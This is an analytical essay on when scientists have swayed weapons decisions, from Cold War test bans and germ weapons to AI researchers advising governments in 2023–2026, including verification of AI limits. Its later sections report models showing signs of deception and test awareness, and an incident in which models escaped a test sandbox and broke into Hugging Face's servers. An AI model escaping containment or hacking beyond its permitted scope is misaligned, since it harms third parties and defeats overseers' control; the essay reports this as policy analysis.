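| Garwin, Bethe and others on missile defence, 1965–72 | PSAC, Congress, Pugwash | Cheap to defeat | Before full deployment | Joint Chiefs | Wigner, Wohlstetter | ABM Treaty | Moderate |
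| Rathjens and Ruina on MIRVs, 1969 | Memorandum to Kissinger | A halt is verifiable | Flight tests under way | Joint Chiefs | None prominent | Rejected | None |
| Meselson on germ weapons, 1969 | Kissinger, PSAC panel | Cheap weapons help weaker states | Review, new president | Joint Chiefs, briefly | None prominent | Renounced | Moderate for the panel, weak for Meselson |
| Meselson on toxins, 1970 | Paper to Kissinger | Poor for retaliation; costs Nixon credit | Choice still open | Pentagon | DuBridge | Renounced | Moderate |
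| Herbicide commission, 1970 | Field study, embassy | The crops fed civilians | Commander already doubtful | Pentagon | Foster's reviewers | Spraying ended | Moderate |
| Meselson and others on binary gas, 1974–87 | Congress, press | Old stocks are enough | Yearly budget votes | Joint Chiefs, White House | Reagan's commission | Delayed, then built | Moderate for the delay |
| Garwin and Bradbury, 1978 | Letter to Carter | Rebuilt warheads need no tests | After rivals had seen Carter | Joint Chiefs | Agnew, Batzel | No treaty | None |
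| Bethe, Garwin and others on SDI, 1983–93 | Press, boycott | Unworkable | After Reagan's speech | White House | Teller | Cancelled after the Cold War | Weak |
| Velikhov and Sakharov on SDI, 1983–87 | Gorbachev, public forum | Cheap countermeasures will do | New leader | Defence industry | None prominent | Official policy changed, some projects continued | Moderate |
| Velikhov, Cochran and von Hippel, 1985–86 | Gorbachev, Soviet Academy | Outsiders can check a halt | Soviet moratorium | Politburo hardliners, Reagan's officials | Livermore managers | Stations built, American tests continued | Moderate |
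| Chang, 1984–88 | CIA informant | Disclosure instead of advice | Change of president | Taiwan's military | None | Programme closed | Moderate |
| Drell's group, 1995 | Commissioned study | Small tests teach little | Treaty talks | Officials who wanted small tests | None prominent | Ban on all nuclear explosions signed | Moderate |
| Russell and others, 2015–26 | Open letters, Geneva talks | Cheap mass killing | Before wide use | United States, Russia and others | Arkin, Horvitz | No ban | None |

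In about ten of these attempts, the government did roughly what the expert wanted. None of the conditions usually offered as explanations was present in all ten and absent from all the failures, so none is both necessary and sufficient for success.

### Access and committees

Experts need some way to get their advice to officials, but they do not need to be friends with a leader. Bohr talked to Roosevelt and Churchill, and Sakharov could telephone Khrushchev, but neither man changed the decision he cared about. Kissinger knew Meselson, Rathjens and Ruina in 1969, but only Meselson got what he wanted.

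Standing committees have a better record. Their members see classified studies, learn which decisions are coming and can answer objections in person. PSAC had these advantages in 1958 and again in the germ weapons review. But Oppenheimer's committee also had them in 1949, when all eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman still went ahead. PSAC's military panel opposed the Safeguard missile defence but did not stop it.

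### Arguments and military value

No government in these cases gave up a weapon because of a moral appeal alone. But appeals to national interest do not distinguish the successes from the failures, because nearly everyone made them. Bohr and Franck warned of an arms race that would endanger their own side, and Sakharov told Khrushchev that more tests would help the Americans.

In *Redefining Science* (2016), the historian Paul Rubinson explains why so many scientists argued this way. The American government treated science as purely technical work for national security and dismissed moral objections to nuclear weapons as "emotional", so many activist scientists kept to technical arguments. Moral opinion still influenced officials when they could treat it as a political fact, as Dulles did in 1958 when he worried about America's "moral isolation". It also helps an expert if people with different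 aims can support the same proposal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, a stable balance and an advantage over the enemy. It argues that successful agreements, including the ABM Treaty, have served more than one of them.

The military value of the weapon is the best single guide to the outcome. The Joint Chiefs cared little about germ weapons and accepted their loss. They wanted the hydrogen bomb, MIRVs and binary gas shells, and eventually got all three. Germ weapons and MIRVs are an especially useful comparison because academics Kissinger knew advised him on both in the first year of Nixon's presidency. But military value was not the only difference between the two cases, since Nixon could renounce germ weapons alone, while a halt to MIRV tests made sense only if the Soviet Union stopped too.

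Edward Teller, who wanted more weapons, had the same kinds of access as the scientists who wanted fewer. He met presidents, testified to Congress and had allies inside the AEC, and he too argued from national security and made use of Soviet advances. He won on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and on missile defence in 1983, when the Joint Chiefs were on his side. He lost in 1963, when they accepted the partial test ban. The only time he lost while the Pentagon agreed with him was in 1958.

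The 1958 moratorium and the toxin decision, in which Nixon also overrode the Pentagon, are among the cases with the best evidence of scientific influence. This is partly because it is hard to show that a scientist made any difference when the armed services are willing to give up a weapon.

### Cheating, public pressure and timing

A technical answer to the fear of cheating matters when an agreement depends on another country's behaviour. PSAC needed one in 1958, and the seismic stations in Kazakhstan later gave members of Congress another. Nixon renounced germ weapons without any way of checking on the Soviet Union because his decision did not depend on Soviet compliance. Verification can remove an objection to stopping, but officials must also want to stop. The 1952 proposal to halt hydrogen bomb tests and the 1969 proposal to halt MIRV tests both offered verification, and both failed.

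Von Hippel concluded in 2024 that scientists have been able to change nuclear policy "when there is public interest". His best example is the 1945 dispute over who should control atomic research. The War Department drafted a bill that younger scientists feared would put even university research under military secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. The younger scientists opened a small office in Washington, where members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them, and by the end of the year the bill had stalled. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. The scientists' influence faded as the public lost interest.

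Public pressure also helped to move missile defences away from American suburbs and to bring about the 1958 moratorium. But it did little for the opponents of SDI, even though a large movement against nuclear weapons supported them. Wu stopped a purchase in Taiwan, and Meselson won the argument over toxins, with hardly any public involvement. Public pressure often makes a government act without determining what it does. Nixon responded to the suburban protests by moving the interceptors to missile fields, which allowed the programme to continue.

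A policy review or a new leader gives an opportunity both to advisers who oppose a weapon and to those who favour it. Laird's review helped Meselson in 1969, and Gorbachev's arrival helped Velikhov. But Truman's 1949 review led to the hydrogen bomb, and Reagan appointed a science adviser whom Teller had recommended. Garwin made much the same case about ageing warheads in 1978 and 1995. In 1995 the Cold War was over, a treaty was under negotiation, and four veterans of the weapons laboratories signed the study with him.

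### Communities of experts

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction* that leaders turn to an "epistemic community" when they are uncertain, often after a crisis or shock. He defined this as a network of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to advance. The specialists explain the problem and may change what leaders think is in their country's interest. This fits the 1957 launch of Sputnik, after which Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House. But the Soviet atomic test of 1949 was an equal shock, and it strengthened Teller's position. The theory is better at predicting when leaders will ask for advice than which advice they will take.

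Haas also observed that when experts split into rival camps, officials tend to settle the issue on political grounds. Physicists were divided in nearly all the nuclear cases. Teller and Bethe used the same physics and accepted the same calculations about muffled explosions, but they wanted different policies. Haas's definition therefore places them in different epistemic communities even though they shared a profession. This definition makes the theory hard to test, because it excludes from the group any scientist who rejects the group's policy.

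Emanuel Adler applied the idea to the ABM Treaty. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he argued that American specialists developed the theory of arms control, their government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. He described the specialists as an alliance of factions united mainly against common rivals, which fits the record better than a single community would. He gives less credit to Soviet officials, some of whom independently doubted that anyone could defend a whole country against missiles.

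Evangelista focused on contacts between Soviet and Western scientists and found that their influence extended beyond technical subjects to debates about reducing conventional forces. This is evidence against the idea that scientists mattered only because they knew things officials did not. But the Soviet leadership controlled many of these contacts. *The paradox of state strength* cites party archives showing that in January 1960 the president of the Soviet Academy and Yevgeni Fedorov, the chief Soviet expert at Geneva, asked the Central Committee to approve a delegation to a Pugwash meeting about nuclear tests. The committee's Secretariat took up the matter on 23 February. In Czechoslovakia, according to a review published by H-Diplo, the Communist Party prevented scientists from taking part independently. Western scientists could reach Soviet colleagues partly because the Soviet party had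 decided that the meetings were useful.

### Whether leaders pick the scientists who agree with them

Sceptics say that advice has little effect because leaders choose advisers who already agree with them. Haas accepted that this happens, and wrote that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen and may blame them if it fails. Eisenhower's change of advisers in 1957 is the best test of this claim among these cases, because the same president heard one group of scientists and then another.

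Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, concluded from government archives and private papers that Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban but faced continual resistance from his early advisers, above all Strauss and Teller. According to Snead's (2008) review of the book, Eisenhower had wanted a ban since at least 1954, and Strauss kept almost all dissenting opinions from him until the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) began to advise him. If that is right, Eisenhower's wishes alone cannot explain why his policy changed, because they stayed the same.

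Eisenhower was probably not looking only for support for a test ban when he brought in the scientists. Sputnik prompted the move, and the new committee worked mostly on stronger defences and included weapons scientists such as York. The sceptics can reply that he knew whom he was bringing in, because Rabi had chaired the committee that became PSAC and had told him by August 1956 that the United States could accept a ban.

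Greene's account also raises a doubt about Eisenhower himself, who could have sent for Bethe in 1955. A reviewer in Technology and Culture, quoted by Greene's publisher, expected controversy over what the book implied about Eisenhower's control of his own administration. Eisenhower may have wanted a ban less strongly than Greene believes, or may not have realised how one-sided the advice he received was. In either case, PSAC gave him his first convincing military argument to use against the Pentagon.

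Khrushchev limited inspections and the U-2 affair damaged the talks, so Snead's review is too simple in attributing the later failure to reach a treaty largely to the lack of scientific agreement. Disagreement among scientists also does not always prevent limits on weapons. Weapons scientists testified on both sides of the partial test ban in 1963, and the Senate approved it by a wide margin.

Nixon is a clearer example of a leader selecting his advisers. He inherited PSAC, used it when it suited him and abolished it after some of its members opposed him in public. Choosing advisers this way affects the next decision more than the current one.

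Recent research finds a similar pattern in how American politicians use published science. A study in *Science* led by Dashun Wang and Alexander Furnas found that the parties differ systematically in the amount, content and character of the research they cite, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Study Finds Science Used Differently by Policymakers in Different Parties* (2025). Ruiz-Branch's *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science* reports that congressional committees drew on research almost twice as often under Democrats as under Republicans, and that the gap among think tanks was fivefold.

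A second study, Furnas and Wang's *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (2026), examined congressional reports, hearings and think-tank publications. These documents contained about 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers, and both parties had cited only 6.7 per cent of the papers, or roughly 13,000, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. A citation does not show that a paper changed anyone's mind, and these studies leave out classified advice, which mattered in many of the weapons cases. They suggest that a scientist who wants support from both parties has only a small body of research that both already cite to build on.

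### Scientists' political judgement

Choosing a scientist often means choosing a political outlook as well. Gilpin's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962) traced the conflict among scientists since the Second World War. According to a Federation of American Scientists essay of the same title, he divided them into three schools. The "control" school wanted international agreements backed by inspection. The "finite containment" school accepted nuclear weapons as a way of restraining the Soviet Union but resisted ever more powerful ones. The "infinite containment" school, which included Teller and Lawrence, thought the arms race would continue until the political conflict behind it ended.

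These disagreements were about Soviet intentions and the causes of war, on which physicists had no special knowledge. In *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review of Gilpin's book, Levine argued that technical advice cannot be separated from political choice, which in a democracy belongs to elected officials. Adler quotes the historian Margaret Gowing, who found the atomic scientists "remarkably like the politicians".

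Gilpin's remedy was to make scientists of opposed political views argue with one another, and to have experts from inside and outside government work together on studies for months. Two of the more effective efforts, Bethe's working group of 1958 and Drell's study of 1995, resembled what he recommended. Neither group was evenly balanced, but each had members whom opponents of a test ban had reason to trust.

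### The price of working inside

Bridger found in *Scientists at War* (2015) that American scientists' influence was already declining under Nixon and had almost vanished by the 1980s. She credits Wiesner with an essential part in the 1963 treaty, and DuBridge and others with pushing Nixon to support the Geneva Protocol and limit defoliants. In a 2016 review of the book, the political scientist Jacques Hymans concluded more broadly from her evidence that scientists could win "course corrections" while they accepted the government's general policy, but that officials listened less as the scientists' disagreement grew. Being ignored, he added, made the scientists more hostile.

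Bridger suggests that elite scientists lost influence when defence research spread to new companies and less prestigious universities. Hymans doubts this, partly because Bridger read the papers of elite scientists but not those of their supposed replacements. He proposes that professors had lost power within their own universities, or that religious appeals had displaced science in Reagan's politics. The evidence does not settle the question. The 1995 study is an exception to the decline, because by then a scientific panel could again support a policy the president wanted.

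Insiders often limited their requests to keep their influence. In October 1957 Rabi settled for requesting a study, PSAC did not oppose the Hardtack tests, and Meselson did not challenge the army's case for nerve gas in his paper on toxins. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) offers a mathematical model that may help explain such caution. An expert receives private evidence and recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The decision-maker always accepts a safe recommendation but accepts a risky one more often if the expert has a good reputation, which the results can raise or lower. The expert recommends the risky option only when the evidence is strong enough, and concern for reputation can raise that threshold. If officials regard keeping a weapon as safe and giving it up as risky, an adviser may keep quiet about doubts that a less cautious scientist would voice.

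Scientists who stayed outside government also came under suspicion. After Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in 1950, the authorities put scientists who favoured arms control agreements under heavy surveillance, von Hippel writes. A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and asked whether Communists had helped his campaign.

Rubinson's earlier dissertation, *Containing science*, described the result of government pressure as the "consistent defeat" of scientists' dissent. Officials questioned the loyalty of scientists who made moral arguments, countered technical arguments by promoting pro-nuclear scientists, and sometimes borrowed their critics' arguments. Oppenheimer's lost clearance and Teller's access fit this description. The 1958 moratorium fits it poorly, because the scientists who won had the president's support. Rubinson may be right that scientists never ended the arms race,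 but they did change individual decisions within it.

### Few cases and generous memories

The seven explanations tested above are personal access, a standing committee, appeals to national interest, low military value, an answer to cheating, public pressure, and a review or new leader. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways (2^7), and 23 cases can cover at most 23 of those. No method can reliably separate seven causes with so few cases.

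The 23 attempts are not independent either. Garwin took part in five of them and Meselson in four. PSAC's success in 1958 gave it the standing to advise on germ weapons eleven years later. Its members' public dissent then led to its abolition, so later experts could not advise through it. Soviet and American decisions also influenced each other.

The surviving evidence is also biased towards successes. Scientists who helped to bring about a treaty write memoirs, give interviews and win prizes, and their colleagues repeat the story. Von Hippel's 2024 essay began as a talk at a meeting in Trieste on mobilising physicists internationally, which called for encouraging examples. Builders exaggerate their influence too, as Agnew did when he boasted of having "turned Carter around". Many failures left little trace, since a scientist who raised a doubt with a superior and then went back to work had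 no reason to write about it.

Later advocates then choose their examples from the famous cases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Pugwash as a well-known example of scientists reducing the role of nuclear arms, although historians still disagree about how much credit Pugwash deserves.

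## AI researchers advising governments on advanced AI, 2023–2026

The researchers who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons relied on open letters and talks to diplomats. Those who worry about advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models that can write software and carry out long tasks on their own, have had much better access to governments. Since 2023 governments have founded institutes to test these models and commissioned scientific reports on them, and company heads have met presidents and prime ministers. The advisers mostly warn about misuse, such as a model helping an amateur attack a power grid or grow a dangerous virus, and about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues unintended goals and its makers cannot stop it.

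### Institutes, reports and panels

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests companies' models for dangerous abilities and advises ministers. Its staff evaluated more than 30 leading models in about two years, according to *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the British trade association techUK. In 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and a former OpenAI employee, his AI adviser, a position similar to the one Killian held under Eisenhower. The American counterpart, founded within the Commerce Department in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when Trump's officials dropped "safety" from its name. Neither government gave its institute the power to stop a release, and both institutes began by testing models that companies had agreed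 to share.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped to make modern AI possible, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at a British summit requested in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), written with more than 100 experts, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how to make it safe. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD named advisers, but the experts controlled the content. In an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", when models began to show early signs of deception and of noticing that they were being tested.

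The experts led by Bengio describe risks and leave the choice of policy to governments. In a conference session summarised in dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, Bengio and another speaker said that a layer was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, and that scientists could set out policy options without choosing one. Killian's staff did this for Eisenhower in 1958.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, despite an American objection. The panel summarises research for a yearly meeting of governments and is not allowed to prescribe policy. It is too new for anyone to judge its influence.

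### Private dialogues and company staff

Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, began the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the 1955 manifesto of Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. Yao's government respects him, as the Soviet government respected Millionshchikov, the academician who hosted the missile defence talks. Xi wrote Yao a friendly letter in 2024, though it was about his teaching and research.

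The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the statement, in which participants expected people with little technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year and thought biological misuse would soon follow. They asked states to treat both as a common threat.

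Other groups are working on vocabulary. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, has published three reports on AI terms from its dialogue with American experts. The mismatched English and Russian texts of the 1958 Geneva report showed why this is worth doing. *Singapore Consensus 2026* sets out research priorities from a meeting in May 2026, with contributors from Huawei and several Chinese universities. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student essay from China Focus, argues that joint research of this kind grew while cooperation between the two governments broke down.

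Staff at AI companies have the most up-to-date knowledge of advanced AI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The next day more than 100 experts, including company employees, met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues, who helped to organise the meeting, point out in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that companies usually recognise a serious risk long before governments can respond, but need weapons specialists to judge how dangerous it is. They want a standing forum where companies and weapons specialists would decide together which AI abilities need limits.

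### Who persuaded Britain to hold a summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letters on autonomous weapons, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. Bengio and Russell signed it. No company is known to have paused because of it. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Six days later all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak responded publicly to the statement the next day, and on 7 June announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety.

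At Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration accepting that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also led to Bengio's report and helped launch the British institute.

The order of events suggests that researchers' warnings influenced Sunak's choice of subject. But no published paper from the time seems to show who proposed the summit, and Sunak also wanted Britain to attract AI companies and lead the debate on regulating them. Advice is also hard to separate from lobbying here, because the three men who visited him ran the companies he hoped to attract. The summit produced testing and information, but did not require any company to refrain from building a model.

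The link between advice and decision is clearer in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill that Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had supported, and asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, for advice on a better one. Their report of June 2025 recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of accidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law that did all three. Like the Bletchley summit, the law made companies disclose more but did not require them to stop building anything.

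### From Mythos to the Super Intelligence Force

The Mythos model seems to have influenced American officials more than any adviser did. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the model appeared to have "spooked" Trump's officials into talking to China. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) noted that earlier talks had failed but thought this attempt could be different. According to The Wire China, the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools.

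*Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, describes unofficial work by some Americans on loss of control before that summit. Kelly had served twice on the National Security Council staff and Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, so they knew how officials prepare a summit. Their subject is close to unexpected behaviour by AI systems, and the timing is consistent with their having influenced the agenda, but no public evidence shows that they put that topic on it.

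In September the advice became public and much more alarming. On the 8th, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. On the 12th, Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump replied the next day, blaming "negative forces" for the warnings and saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two weeks later, he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and compared the warnings to other supposed hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

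On 29 September Trump met the company heads at the White House, and six companies signed an accord with him. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also promised to guard against AI systems gaining unauthorised access, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

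On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he had met with the company heads the week before. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups that Trump said the task force would consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not include universities or independent scientists.

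Trump had clearly heard the warnings before he made these decisions. He rejected the slowdown that Amodei had asked for and agreed to measures the companies could easily tolerate. Nixon had responded similarly to the suburban protests against missile defence. No memorandum or set of minutes yet shows who suggested the task force. Recent incidents and public alarm might have led to such a task force without Amodei.

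On 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Two months earlier, Trump had refused to cooperate with China on AI. The short Chinese record of the meeting does not explain the change, and no adviser can yet show that they caused it.

### Loss of control in Chinese official writing

*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 24 July 2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, discussed an incident that OpenAI had just disclosed. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with weakened safeguards when they escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, might hold the test materials, and broke into its servers.

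The commentary quoted Hinton, who had told a conference in Shanghai in 2025 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of escaping control completely. It also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who expect AI to take over are largely projecting human behaviour onto machines.

On 16 November Qiushi itself printed a stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

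Scientists' words had therefore reached people who write for the party. A Chinese newspaper also reported on the three Anthropic researchers two days after the Axios story, according to a translation in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). But the November essay cites Xi and no scientist, and Chinese officials were already worried. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, cites statements going back to a 2017 government plan.

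The essay also suits Chinese diplomacy. 青原 criticises countries that restrict technology exports and form exclusive clubs, and promotes an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. Sakharov's article on fallout similarly suited Khrushchev in 1958. 青原 wants AI to remain under human control but does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would leave out the dangers it describes. Scientists may well have supplied some of the vocabulary, but there is no evidence that they changed Chinese policy.

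### Abilities that governments can do without

In the weapons cases, how much the armed forces wanted the weapon best predicted the outcome. By that measure, advanced AI is a very hard case. Armies and intelligence agencies want it, companies are spending enormous sums on it, and many people find it useful every day. Meselson could tell a president that the country already had a substitute for biological weapons, but no adviser can say that about general-purpose AI.

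Meselson's argument does fit some narrow AI abilities. No government needs a public chatbot that can teach a novice to grow a dangerous pathogen, and such a model would give weak groups a way to threaten strong countries. Companies would lose few sales by blocking the ability, and Herzog and colleagues note that several have added restrictions for this reason. The argument is harder to apply to cyberattacks because governments carry them out themselves. Governments might agree to keep the best tools from criminals, as the London scientists proposed, but are unlikely to give up their own.

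The advisers have also needed governments to have decisions to make. The incidents of 2026 led to some such decisions, as the army's nerve gas accidents did before Nixon's review. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes how agents escaping test environments intensified the debate in both countries. Disclosed accidents can prompt a review, but they don't determine its conclusions.

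### Advisers who work for the developers

In 1958, the government owned the weapons laboratories, and Bethe's working group could see their secrets. Today, the company that built a new model has the most important information about it, and the people who understand the model best usually work for the company and own shares in it. An official can ask these employees for advice, or ask an independent academic such as Bengio, who may not have seen the model.

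It is unclear how much weight an official should give a company head who asks for a slowdown. Amodei was speaking against his company's immediate interest, which usually makes a statement more credible. But a company near the front of the field might benefit if everyone stopped where they were, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The same suspicion exists between countries. Thorbecke reports that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back.

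An adviser with a financial interest may still be right, and officials may still listen. Carter listened to the weapons laboratory directors in 1978 although their laboratories depended on nuclear testing. Government AI testing institutes may partly solve the problem of conflicts of interest by hiring people from AI companies and giving them access to models, but the institutes still depend on the companies' cooperation.

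No current channel has all the advantages PSAC had in 1958. The British institute probably comes closest. The ten-person board that Trump planned might have been similar, depending on who sat on it and whom they answered to.

### Checking an agreement on AI

A government that agreed to limit AI would want to know whether others were keeping the agreement. Most current proposals for checking this start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to check all computing beyond that amount.

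Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip sustains 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A run at the limit would take 100 days on about 11,600 chips, and a data centre that size is hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, after three years about 1,450 chips could train such a model in the same time, and the treaty's original limit would not cover it.

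In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as chips, and lists 28 possible ways to check restrictions on research.

| What inspectors need to know | Proposed method | State of the method in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the chips are | Tracking chips, visiting data centres | Closest to use |
| How much computing a chip has done | A meter built into the chip | Still in research and development |
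| What the chips were computing | Records of data entering and leaving, proof of a training run | Still in research and development |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Whistleblowers, searches, reviews of training code, intelligence | Varies; some methods not ready |
| Whether a violator can be stopped | Off-switches in the hardware | Still in research and development |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware-based methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready. One difficulty is that rival governments may not trust any processor the other side could have tampered with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips without relying on such a processor. Inspectors would still have to check this raw evidence against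 the work the owner had declared.

AI inspectors have no equivalent of the distant seismometers that the Geneva experts of 1958 could use, so they would probably need access to data centres from the start. Disputes over foreign inspectors blocked a complete nuclear test ban for decades.

Detection may not need to be perfect if cheating is risky enough, as the CIA's member of Bethe's group had said of nuclear tests. That reasoning works if a country gains little from one secret violation, but an AI developer might need only one successful training run.

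### Objections to the weapons comparison

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American policy institute, rejects the comparison: "AI is not a weapon." He thinks AI can improve existing weapons, and that governments should respond by amending existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. An agreement on AI would need a shared fear like the one that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and limits that inspectors could measure. Missile export rules use range and payload, but nobody understands AI well enough to choose equivalent numbers that would last.

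Lewis is right that weapons treaties are a poor model for a technology with so many peaceful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model because it restricts chemicals that industry also needs, but its negotiators knew which chemicals made nerve gas. Lewis's advice to start with existing treaties also fits the cases where Meselson's argument works best. The talks between Trump and Xi weaken Lewis's claim that Beijing will not discuss the subject seriously, although they have produced little in public so far.

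He also disagrees with Herzog and colleagues about the role of companies. He thinks letting business leaders take part as equals would turn negotiations into seminars. Companies helped design chemical weapons inspections, but governments decided whether to have them. That division of work might suit AI too.

Trump objects that restraint would give away a lead, and Sakharov's judgement that Stalin would not have matched American restraint gives this some support. Being first is an advantage if AI behaves like an ordinary weapon, but it could be the most dangerous position if companies cannot control the most powerful systems. Whether people have good reason to race therefore depends on whether they expect to keep control, and no weapons case can settle whether that expectation is right.

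*Before parity*, in China Books Review, argues that serious talks on control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable abilities, as talks with Moscow did. The nuclear record only partly supports this. The Soviet Union accepted the 1958 testing moratorium and the 1963 test ban treaty while the United States was ahead. But Eisenhower liked a halt partly because it would preserve that lead, and a country that is behind is likely to recognize that motive. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, favors narrow talks combined with maximum pressure. Pressure may preserve a lead, but it also reinforces Beijing's suspicion that safety warnings are a way to hold it back.

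### Inferences for advisers

The inferences below come from the weapons cases. "Strong" means several cases, or papers from the time, support the inference. "Weak" means it rests on one case or on a doubtful comparison with AI.

1. Address the exact choice the official has to make (strong). Meselson's paper on toxins and Drell's study of small nuclear tests both did this while the question was open. Bengio's report does not try to, so someone else must turn its evidence into options.

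2. Explain what happens if a rival goes ahead (strong). Killian had a convincing answer in 1958, and Oppenheimer's committee did not have one in 1949. An adviser who asks for an AI slowdown will need one about China.

3. Begin with abilities that governments do not want (strong for weapons, weak for AI in general). Nixon's different decisions on germ weapons and MIRVs are the clearest comparison. Help with making pathogens is a promising subject for an agreement. A halt to all advanced AI would ask governments to give up much more.

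4. Include people whom the opponents trust (strong). Drell's study and Bethe's working group both did this. A panel on AI would need engineers from the companies and people from the intelligence agencies as well as their critics.

5. Work on verification early, but do not expect it to create the wish for an agreement (strong). The stations in Kazakhstan helped supporters of a test ban, but the verifiable proposals of 1952 and 1969 still failed.

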